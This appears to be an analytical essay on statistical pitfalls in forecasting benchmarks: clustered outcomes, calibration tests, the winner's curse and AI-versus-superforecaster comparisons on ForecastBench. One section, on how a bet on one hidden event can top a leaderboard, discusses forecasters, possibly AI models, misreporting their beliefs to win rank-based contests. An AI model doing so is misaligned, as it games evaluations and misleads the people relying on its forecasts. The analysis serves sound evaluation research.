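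When outcomes are positively correlated within bins, N in this rule should be the effective sample size. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions and a design effect of 5, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 if the questions were independent.

The calibration error in the Brier split has the same bias. For the 50 forecasts of 20%, chance adds 0.003 on average if the outcomes are independent and 0.035 if they form one cluster with a correlation of 0.2. Discrimination also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance makes the bins look more different. An analyst can reduce the bias in calibration error by subtracting each bin's estimated variance from its squared gap, if the variance estimate accounts for clustering.

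### Testing the whole curve

The resampling methods for score differences also work for calibration, but the analyst has to rebuild the whole curve in each resample:

1. Before seeing the outcomes, choose the clusters or time blocks and a small number of bins.
2. Resample whole clusters or blocks thousands of times, keeping each forecast with its outcome.
3. In each resample, recalculate every bin's gap between its share of yes answers and its average forecast. Refit the slope and intercept too.
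4. Use the standard deviation of each bin's resampled gaps as its standard error.
5. In each resample, find the bin whose gap has moved furthest from its original value, measured in that bin's standard errors. Record that distance.
6. Take the distance that 95% of resamples do not exceed, and draw a band of that many standard errors around every point.

The result is a *simultaneous band*, which should contain the whole true curve about 95% of the time. If the diagonal leaves the band in any bin, that is evidence of miscalibration. Ten separate 95% intervals are less reliable, because at least one would miss the truth about 40% of the time if the bins were independent. With ten independent bins, the simultaneous band would extend 2.8 standard errors from each point, compared with 1.96 for separate intervals. It would be narrower if a shared driver made the bins move together.

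The band requires several clusters in each bin, because a bin with only one has the same gap in every resample that includes that cluster.

ECE needs a different test because each resample adds noise to an estimate that is already too high. One approximate method adapts the wild cluster bootstrap. The analyst subtracts each forecast from its outcome, flips the signs of all the differences in randomly chosen clusters, and recalculates ECE. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large ECE could be by chance for a calibrated forecaster. An observed ECE above 95% of these values is evidence of miscalibration.

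### Testing recalibration on a later period

Recalibration adjusts forecasts to correct past errors, so it can treat one outcome of a shared driver as a lasting bias. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 20% to each mpox question, but the virus stays contained and only 5% resolve yes. An analyst who recalibrates on some of these questions will lower forecasts of 20% to 5%.

This change would look successful if tested on other questions about the same outbreak, because the expected Brier score would fall from 0.070 to 0.0475. For a new outbreak, where the virus may spread, the expected score would worsen by the same amount, from 0.160 to 0.1825.

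In a sound test, the analyst fits the correction on one period and applies it unchanged to a later period that doesn't overlap the first. The analyst then compares the Brier scores of the original and recalibrated forecasts question by question, and resamples clusters of related questions to estimate the uncertainty in the difference.

Clustering is especially important here because recalibration moves all forecasts of the same probability in the same direction. If their outcomes are positively correlated, the differences between their original and recalibrated scores are too.

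### Calibration claims from 2025 and 2026

A model's accuracy ranking doesn't show how well calibrated it is. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has the best Brier score but the fourth-best ECE, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 11th for Brier score and third for ECE. The claims below therefore come from studies that measured calibration, recalibration or the accuracy of predicted ranges. One of these, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), tests whether more capable models make worse forecasts when rapid growth may suddenly end.

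| Source | Statistic | Questions and events | How it measures uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | ECE of 0.030 for OpenAI's o3, 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for market prices | 72,136 markets on 1,367 events | No interval for ECE |
| Metaculus | Brier gain from recalibration of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions | Bot forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 | p-values of 0.00052 and 0.000053, with no mention of clusters |
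| Murphy | ECE of 0.083 for a forecasting agent | 154 outcomes on 80 questions | No interval for ECE |
| Merrill and colleagues | Correlations of −0.41 to −0.67 between model capability and forecast quality on real data | Includes 60 countries in one pandemic and 1,339 measles series from 35 seasons | Intervals for correlations across about 30 models |

**Prophet Arena** has about 53 markets per event. Its Brier score weights events equally, while its ECE weights markets equally. Many events have mutually exclusive outcomes, as in the papal example, and three-quarters of the events are about sport. The team repeated its Brier comparison with a more even mix of topics, but the published check does not cover ECE.

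If the 72,136 markets were independent and evenly spread over the bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.004. If each event provided only as much information as one question, its ECE would be about 0.027, close to o3's 0.030. The second assumption probably understates the information in events with mutually exclusive outcomes, but it could overstate the information in the whole dataset if a few events contain a large share of the markets.

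The team's public random subset of 100 events gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. On this subset, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from last to second for ECE among the five models, and Grok 4's ECE went from 0.043 to 0.117. Rewording the prompt on the same events changed Grok 4's ECE much less, to between 0.102 and 0.124.

On this evidence, the order of the best models is uncertain. The finding that DeepSeek-R1 is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.165 on the full set, is more likely to be reliable. All five models the paper highlights have a lower ECE than market prices, but testing this claim requires intervals for the differences in ECE, calculated with all the markets on the same event kept together.

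The paper also finds that models may lean towards yes. Asking separately for the probabilities of yes and no, then combining the answers, lowered ECE for four of the five models. Because all five forecast the same 100 events, this is weaker support than if each model had forecast a separate set of events.

In Metaculus's recalibration result, the gain has a tipping point of 3.1 on yes-or-no questions and 4.2 on multiple-choice questions, assuming the p-values are two-sided and treat questions as independent. The yes-or-no gain would lose significance with a correlation of 0.24 within clusters of ten questions, or 0.11 within clusters of 20.

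According to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, the first-quarter tournament had 424 questions, of which Metaculus annulled 15, and 57% were yes-or-no, or roughly 235. Murphy uses 113 yes-or-no questions from the second quarter, 64 of them about domestic politics or geopolitics. Many resolved on the tournament's final deadline, 1 July 2025. It is therefore plausible that the questions form clusters large enough to overturn the result.

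Metaculus doesn't say in its summary whether the p-values are based on variation between questions or between bots. If they are based on variation between bots, they show that recalibration helped many bots on these questions, but not that it would help on new ones. Metaculus also doesn't say whether it fitted and tested the correction on different questions.

Metaculus could settle much of this with data it already has, by fitting the correction on the first quarter and testing it on the second, resampling by event. Both quarters had yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the first quarter's questions were due to resolve within that quarter.

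Murphy's forecasting agent had an ECE of 0.083 on 154 outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 if those outcomes were independent and evenly spread over ten bins, so the agent's score is compatible with good calibration but does not establish it. The best alternative method had an ECE of 0.093, and 154 outcomes are probably too few to distinguish the two.

Murphy also tried recalibration and found no statistically clear gain for an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, recalibration improved the Brier Index by 0.7 to 1.8 points, with larger gains on questions where the agent did not see a market price.

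Both sets of results come from ForecastBench questions. For the main comparison, Murphy fitted the correction to all forecasts except the one being tested, so the training data could include forecasts of the same question with different dates. Murphy acknowledges that this may make the results too optimistic, and they do not show how recalibration would perform on unseen questions. The lack of a clear gain for Gemini is therefore more convincing than a small gain would have been.

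*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) finds that four models make similar predictions over 104 matches but "diverge sharply in calibration". Comparing two models' average forecasts on the same matches can show that they differ in confidence, whatever the results, but which model is better calibrated depends on the results.

With 104 independent forecasts in ten bins of equal count, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10. One team's unexpected strength can also affect several matches. The project has released its data and odds, so other researchers can test the claim by resampling teams or match days. Even then, the test would cover only one tournament.

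Merrill and colleagues asked models to forecast five points on a range of possible values, including the 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. On series with accelerating growth that might suddenly reverse, more capable models set the 90th percentile too high and had worse overall scores. This problem does not always show up in yes-or-no questions. In simulated game worlds, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but worse scores for their full ranges at the longest horizon.

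The real data contain far fewer independent histories than series. The 60 countries faced the same COVID-19 pandemic, and the 19 US cities in the housing data went through the same crash. Testing 30 models on these series does not add independent histories. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had reversed, and this choice counts against any model that predicted continued growth.

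Simulated epidemics provide a cleaner test of the mechanism. Across 50 simulations, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, compared with +0.61 for series that grew at a steady rate before a similar fall. But an intervention ends growth in every simulated epidemic, so the test cannot show how well models estimate the chance of a reversal.

The measles data are the best real-world evidence because the researchers did not select seasons by how they turned out. The correlation was −0.41 at 20 weeks, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.03. More capable models set higher upper limits, which fitted severe seasons better but worsened their scores in ordinary ones, so the result depends on the mix of seasons. Resampling the 35 seasons would show how much that mix matters. The scores also measure both calibration and how informative the ranges are. A direct calibration test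 would count how often outcomes exceeded each model's 90th percentile, again grouped by season.

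## How a bet on one hidden event can top a leaderboard

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that all depend on one fair coin flip. Every answer is yes if the coin lands heads and no if it lands tails. An honest forecaster gives 50% on each question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 however the coin lands. A bettor gives either 100% on every question or 0% on every question, and scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The bettor's expected score is therefore 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's. But if one bettor backs heads and another backs tails, one of them always finishes first with a perfect score.

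Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Trying to finish first is a different goal, because losing by a little is then as bad as losing by a lot.

Even a small bet, such as giving 60% on every question, beats the honest forecaster half the time. It scores 0.16 on heads and 0.36 on tails, so its expected score of 0.26 is only 0.01 worse than the honest forecaster's. MacKay (2025) calculates in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster with errors of ten points would beat a perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 independent questions and 2% of the time over 400. When a single coin decides every question, the chance stays at 50% however many questions the organiser adds.

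### Betting on an election

Paleka and colleagues apply this argument to questions that depend on the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each event's probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A forecaster who only wants to come first can assume one winner and submit the forecasts for that case.

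For example, suppose that two parties each have a 50% chance of winning, and that each of several policies has an 80% chance of being enacted under one party and 20% under the other. The honest forecast for each policy is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the right winner can expect 0.16, and one who assumes the wrong winner 0.52. Paleka and colleagues add that the best outcome to bet on may be the one that would make later events easier to predict, even if it is less likely.

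Their formal example uses the coins described earlier, whose chance of heads is 2/3 or 1/3 depending on a hidden coin. The table gives each forecaster's expected log score per flip.

| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Bets on tails | 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Honest | 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

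The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both columns. The honest forecaster wins only if the share of heads falls between about 42% and 58%, which happens 14% of the time with ten flips and about 4% with 100. Adding questions therefore helps the bettors here, although it normally helps the best forecaster.

### What human contestants have done

Prizes for the top places reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even when questions share no hidden driver. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster can win whenever the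 event happens.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a simulated contest with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants. A forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them, 16.2% when distorting one forecast and 17.3% when distorting two. These gains are the best found among many distortions, so chance probably inflates them slightly. The benefit of distorting one forecast shrank considerably in contests with more than about ten questions, but those questions were independent. With a hundred questions about one election, the incentive could be as strong as in a much smaller contest.

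Ryan Kupyn, who won a contest in which 508 people answered 71 questions, described making a correlated bet (Astral Codex Ten, *Who Predicted 2022*, 2023). He thought that other entrants underrated the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also move inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave those questions higher probabilities than he would have in isolation, aiming for what he called a "high-variance (or leveraged) outcome". He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant without an invasion. His win was partly due to judgement, since he did disagree with the crowd about the invasion, but the related questions magnified the reward.

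The entrant in eighth place also said he had maximised his chance of winning instead of his expected score. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, so that contestants who are behind cannot gamble on the last few questions. That would not have prevented Kupyn's bet, which he placed before any outcomes were known.

### Winning without intending to bet

Nobody has shown that AI models deliberately bet this way. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do, partly because a model's forecasts are often inconsistent with one another, and betting on a hidden event requires making the same assumption on every question.

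But a leaderboard can select for such bets even when nobody intends them. Suppose 21 models answer the 100 questions that all resolve yes if one fair coin lands heads and no if it lands tails. Because of differences in training, one model gives 40% to every question, the next 41%, and so on up to 60%. The model at 60% wins if the coin lands heads, and the model at 40% wins if it lands tails, each with a score of 0.16. The model at 50%, the correct probability, always finishes 11th, while the winner is always one of the two models with the worst expected score, 0.26.

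If developers then release or build on the winning model, they keep its bias. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same process among people, where forecasters who happen to follow a distorted incentive rank highest.

### The winner's curse

The winning model in this example scored 0.16, but its expected score on the next coin is 0.26. The best observed score tends to overstate the winner's true performance because choosing the top score selects for luck as well as skill. This tendency is called the *winner's curse*.

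Suppose k entries are equally good, each score has a standard error of s, and the errors of any two entries have a correlation of r. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score is too good by an average of

s × √(1 − r) × eₖ,

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.5 for ten entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. With 100 entries and a standard error of 0.01, the winner's Brier score is too good by 0.025 if the errors are independent, but by only 0.008 if their correlation is 0.9.

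High correlations between entries' errors are common because all entries are scored on the same outcomes. A surprise that hurts every entry equally cannot change which one wins. Dependence between questions, however, increases the winner's curse. If it gives the score differences a design effect of 4, their standard error and the winner's curse both double. A hidden driver can also make errors negatively correlated between entries that lean in opposite directions, as with the two bettors.

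Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use a bootstrap in *SOTA or Luck?* to estimate the winner's curse on existing leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks, rank the models again, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full set. They then rescale the result to the full number of tasks. For each task they draw, they keep every model's result, which preserves the correlation between models.

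On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models scored 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than that. The estimation method assumes that tasks are independent, but forecasting questions can share drivers, so a forecasting benchmark would have to draw clusters of questions rather than individual ones.

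The most accurate forecaster may also have little chance of winning. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 independent questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got similar scores, while the less accurate contestants' forecasts varied enough for a few to land closer to the outcomes by luck. When typical errors started at 15 points instead of zero, more accurate contestants won more often. Aldous notes that the model's assumption of independent errors is unrealistic because real forecasters work from the same evidence.

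Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who thinks that, "given enough evaluations", some AI system will beat the benchmark's human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument. The statistics do support it, but only for systems already close to the human score. If 500 systems were all truly five standard errors short of that score, the chance that any would pass it would be less than one in 1,000.

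### Correcting for many entries

If an analyst tests 500 entries against a human benchmark at the 5% level, and all are exactly as good as the humans, about 25 will appear to be better. Three corrections are in common use:

- **Bonferroni** divides the significance level by the number of entries, so each needs a p-value below 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false claim at or below 5%.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 ÷ 500. It accepts the first k entries as better than the benchmark. This limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted, so it finds more real differences than Bonferroni but tolerates some errors.
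- **A bootstrap of the highest score** estimates how large the best lead would be if no entry were truly better. Halbert White introduced the idea in 2000 as the Reality Check. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) credits Peter Hansen with a more powerful version in 2005.

For a forecasting leaderboard, the bootstrap could work as follows:

1. Calculate each entry's average lead over the benchmark, divided by its clustered standard error, and note the largest.
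2. Subtract each entry's average lead from its paired differences, so that no entry has a lead in the adjusted data.
3. Draw whole clusters with replacement, keeping every entry's result on each question.
4. Recalculate the standardised leads and record the largest.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest lead is at least as big as the one observed.

The three methods respond differently when entries' results are related. Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any dependence between entries, but the method becomes too strict when their leads are positively correlated. The bootstrap adapts to the correlation. For 100 entries and a one-sided 5% test, these are the leads the apparent winner needs, in standard errors:

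| Correlation between leads | Bonferroni | Bootstrap of the highest score (ideal result) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 2.37 |

A single entry chosen in advance would need to meet a threshold of only 1.64. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that even unrelated scores produce correlated leads, because every lead subtracts the same benchmark score. The correlation is 0.5 if all scores are equally variable. In their scenarios, 27 related variants of a model require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

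Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps its guarantee under a common form of positive dependence, but its errors then cluster. If one election favours every model with a certain bias, the method may accept dozens of them at once, while in most other periods it accepts none. The guarantee may not apply when some leads are negatively correlated. A stricter version by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli holds under any form of dependence, but for 500 entries it divides every threshold by 6.8.

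None of these corrections can fix p-values that ignore dependence between *questions*. In the coin example, the winning bettor beats the honest forecaster by 0.25 on all 100 questions. In an ordinary t-test, this looks like overwhelming evidence, even with the significance level divided by 500. The bootstrap fails too, because there is only one cluster to resample.

The correlation between entries also depends on what researchers resample. In one model family, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.46 between overall scores when they resampled individual questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects on one of the two tests.

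All three corrections also require counting every attempt. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) criticises the Reality Check for this requirement, because researchers often search through far more models than they can list. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and submitted the best. In a live forecasting contest, a developer cannot know which variant will do best, but can enter several and later publicise only the winner.

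### Remedies and their costs

If forecasters are tested over several non-overlapping periods, each with new forecast dates, a bettor must guess several hidden events correctly to top the leaderboard. In a simple example, each period has its own coin, the honest forecaster scores 0.25 every time, and each bettor picks a side at random in each period.

| Periods | Chance that one bettor beats the honest forecaster | Chance that at least one of 500 bettors does |
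|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 16% |

A few periods are enough to expose a particular bettor, but not to keep lucky bettors off the top of a large leaderboard. Adding periods is slow, since 40 disjoint periods of 90 days take about ten years. Real bets are usually less extreme and real periods contain more than one driver, so the exact numbers will differ.

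Rewards that do not depend on rank alone reduce the incentive to bet. An organiser can pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score, but must then pay mediocre forecasters almost as much as good ones. A lottery needs only one prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy, and they design a lottery that does, even when events are correlated. However, no entrant's chance of winning that lottery can exceed twice that of a random draw, so the best of 300 forecasters has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning.

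*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studies a lottery that increasingly favours the best forecasters as events accumulate. It keeps reports close to honest and reliably picks a good forecaster if each event depends strongly on only a limited block of others. But the number of events the proof requires grows with the square of the block size. For 300 forecasters and a 95% chance of picking one whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, the formula gives about 430,000 events with blocks of one and 11 million with blocks of five. Fewer may be enough in practice, but no current benchmark has enough events for the guarantee to apply.

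Payments and lotteries don't remove the prestige of first place. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, which would defeat the purpose of a public leaderboard.

Paleka and colleagues borrow risk-adjusted scores from finance. These penalise forecasters whose results vary widely. One version divides a forecaster's average lead by its standard deviation. The analyst must measure that variation between periods or drivers, because within one period the winning bettor's lead is the same on every question and looks risk-free. The ratio can also favour timid forecasters. A lead of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a higher ratio than a lead of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.03, although the second forecaster is much more accurate on average. The ratio is also not a proper score, so it gives forecasters new reasons to misreport their probabilities.

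Limiting the number of entries leaves fewer chances for a lucky winner, but the benefit is modest. By the formula above, cutting 500 equally good entries to 100 reduces the winner's curse by only about a sixth, and cutting to ten halves it. A limit may also exclude the best system. Under a milder rule, each developer could enter many variants but would have to name one in advance as its official entry.

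The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is a fresh confirmation round. The organiser picks the winner from one round and judges it only on the next, where it is a single entry chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues tested this idea by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The first-place scores were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and their bootstrap correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

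Splitting one round of forecasting questions in this way would not work, because both halves can depend on the same election. Metaculus faces this problem when it picks its bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer. If those questions share a driver with the ones used for the comparison, bots whose forecasts leaned toward the driver's actual outcome will score better on both sets.

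The 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest was an informal confirmation round. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), five of the top 15 entrants from 2022 took part again and finished at the 88th percentile on average. This suggests that they had real skill and that luck explains much of the rest of their high 2022 rankings, although five volunteers are a small, self-selected group. For AI systems, the main drawback of a confirmation round is delay, because a developer may have replaced the winning model before the round resolves.

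## Published comparisons of AI and human forecasters after correction

In 2024, researchers reported that skilled human forecasters were clearly more accurate than AI models. In results published by 2026, the two were about equally accurate. Most of these comparisons treat questions as independent, so it matters how much dependence between questions would change each result. Figures labelled "recalculated" below come from applying the methods of earlier sections to published numbers and do not appear in the sources.

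### ForecastBench in 2024

Thirty-nine superforecasters, 500 members of the public and 17 language models answered the same 200 ForecastBench questions in July 2024. Karger and colleagues compared the median forecast of each human group with the forecasts from dozens of combinations of model and prompt.

| Forecaster | Dataset score (422 forecasts) | Market score (76 forecasts) | Overall | 95% interval |
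|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.076 to 0.116 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.101 to 0.141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best model) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.099 to 0.146 |

The superforecasters led the best model by 0.026, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value can be this low even though the two intervals overlap because the test uses paired differences. In the paper's statistical appendix, the researchers write that the tests assume questions are independent and that correlated questions could make the researchers overconfident, but that they were "somewhat reassured" by the variety of topics and sources. The appendix does not specify whether a bootstrap draw keeps together the forecasts of the same dataset question at different dates.

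If the p-value is two-sided, the tipping point is a design effect of at least 2.8 (recalculated). The repeated dates add much less variance than that. Under the earlier assumption of random daily changes, outcomes at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days have an average correlation of 0.30, which gives the dataset forecasts a design effect of about 1.8. But the market average counts for half the overall score and is based on far fewer forecasts. If single score differences vary equally on both kinds of question, the market questions contribute about 85% of the variance of the overall lead, so the repeated dates raise that variance by only 13%.

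A design effect of about 3 on the market questions would overturn the result. The effect would be that large if all 76 questions fell into about seven groups of 11, with a correlation of 0.2 between score differences within each group. The round took place less than four months before a US presidential election, so some large groups are likely, but assuming that seven of them covered every market question is a stretch. The comparison also favoured the AI, because Claude's score was the best of dozens and so probably included some luck. The superforecasters' lead in 2024 is therefore probably real.

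A weakness unrelated to dependence is that ForecastBench in 2024 scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 76 market questions had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of their 2024 market scores probably measured closeness to a later crowd forecast.

Karger and colleagues also estimated human scores on the combination questions by treating the two events in each pair as independent. With these questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. This gap is twice as large as the gap without them, even though assuming independence should understate human accuracy, which suggests that models were especially weak at judging two events together. The larger gap does not independently confirm the main result, because the same outcomes settled both sets of questions.

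### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters have not forecast on ForecastBench since that round, so every later comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. For dataset questions, the adjustment uses a *two-way fixed effects* model:

score of forecaster i on question j = effect of forecaster i + difficulty of question j + noise.

A program estimates all the forecaster effects and question difficulties together. This works only if some forecasters link the rounds by taking part in more than one. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on models that took part in between.

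Suppose the linking models scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters in July 2024, and a new model later scores 0.03 better than the linking models. After the adjustment, the new model and the superforecasters appear equal. But if an unexpected event in the months after July 2024 caused 0.01 of the linking models' deficit, the true gap in skill was only 0.02, and the new model is 0.01 better than the superforecasters. The same error affects every later model's comparison with the superforecasters. If ten new models all appear to match the superforecasters, those results are not ten independent pieces of evidence, even if each model answered different questions.

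For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the date forecasts were due. An adjusted score of zero therefore means a forecaster did as well as the market, and a negative score means the forecaster did better. The comparison is fair if the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions.

Dominus checked this with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, but with about 140 entries answering each question, these cover only around 3,000 questions. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher, so forecasters did better relative to the market where the market did badly. Their average score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between questions with the most and least certain market prices, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the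 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. Adjusting for the mix of prices in the human question set changed the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the bias in this comparison is small.

ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its questions to each adjusted score before converting it to the Brier Index, which can mislead readers who compare leaderboards from different dates. As harder questions resolve, that average rises and every forecaster's index falls. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

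The constant also affects ratios of scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, converted the indices back into Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the constant from August, the same difference of 0.020 would make the AI's error about 33% larger (recalculated). The difference between two adjusted scores does not depend on the constant.

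### How much evidence the human baseline provides

By 11 August 2026, the superforecasters' record on ForecastBench consisted of 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset results. The human set had 200 questions, 90 of them market questions, so the 521 results must be forecasts of the other 110 questions at an average of almost five dates each. Dominus refers to these results as questions.

The next table gives recalculated effective sample sizes. The second row assumes that score differences at different dates are as correlated as share-price outcomes would be if prices changed randomly each day. That correlation averages 0.29 for the five dates up to one year. The last three rows also assume that the questions fall into groups of ten, and that score differences on different questions in the same group have the stated correlation.

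| Assumption | Dataset (521) | Market (57) | Overall (578) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts independent | 521 | 57 | 206 |
| Only dates of the same question correlated | 250 | 57 | 186 |
| Groups of ten, ρ = 0.05 | 124 | 39 | 119 |
| Groups of ten, ρ = 0.1 | 82 | 30 | 88 |
| Groups of ten, ρ = 0.2 | 49 | 20 | 58 |

Even if all 578 forecasts were independent, their effective size would be only about 206, because 57 of them determine half the score. More dataset results would barely help, since even a dataset average with no error would raise the overall effective size in the first row only to 228.

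No row allows for a driver that affects the whole round. The data include only one round of human forecasts, so they cannot show how much the superforecasters' lead over the linking models would vary between rounds.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In early 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues put the scores at 0.086 and 0.103 and projected that AI would catch up in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. They attribute part of the later date to the switch to the Brier Index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. They also note that the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line to a few leading models, not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows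 down.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, parity came early in that interval. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The paper tests the hypothesis that each system is exactly as accurate as superforecasters, using one-sided bootstrap p-values. The last two columns of the table show these p-values recalculated as if the bootstrap had missed a design effect of 2 or 4.

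| Developer of the system | Published p-value | Design effect of 2 | Design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| xAI, first submission | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| xAI, second submission | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Correcting for dependence raises every p-value because it accounts for more noise in the data. A reader who takes a high p-value as a sign of parity would wrongly conclude that the systems are closer to the superforecasters than they seemed before the correction.

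The post does not say whether its bootstrap resamples single forecasts, questions or groups of questions, or whether it re-estimates question difficulty in each resample. If the bootstrap keeps the difficulties fixed, the correct p-values would be even higher.

The institute also reports that 17 submissions rank above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions and adds a system once at least 225 of its forecasts have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. By then, only the first of the eight resolution dates, at seven days, has passed. A new system's first ranking therefore depends on the events of a single week, which is the same week for all systems submitted together.

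Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. The institute says its own analysis found early rankings to be robust. Both can be true, because a ranking can be stable overall while systems close to the human score move above and below it.

The institute's post lists several caveats. The human forecasts date from 2024, and extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. The results could shift as more questions resolve. Many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially, so the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority. As of early December, no results from the superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 appear to be public. That round would let analysts pair human and AI scores on the same questions again, though it would add only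 one more block of time.

### Objections that wider intervals cannot address

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the parity claim a week later. Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment's April article says that AI developers now know the question types and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. It also says that a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with an average of about eight on ForecastBench.

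The superforecasters worked alone for only about the first half of the nine-day exercise that Karger and colleagues describe. After that, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. But they made only one set of forecasts and did not update it after the round.

If these objections are correct, the human score is lower than superforecasters could achieve under better conditions. No standard error or bootstrap could measure this bias. Even a very precise comparison with the 2024 snapshot would be weak evidence of how a well-organised team would perform in 2026.

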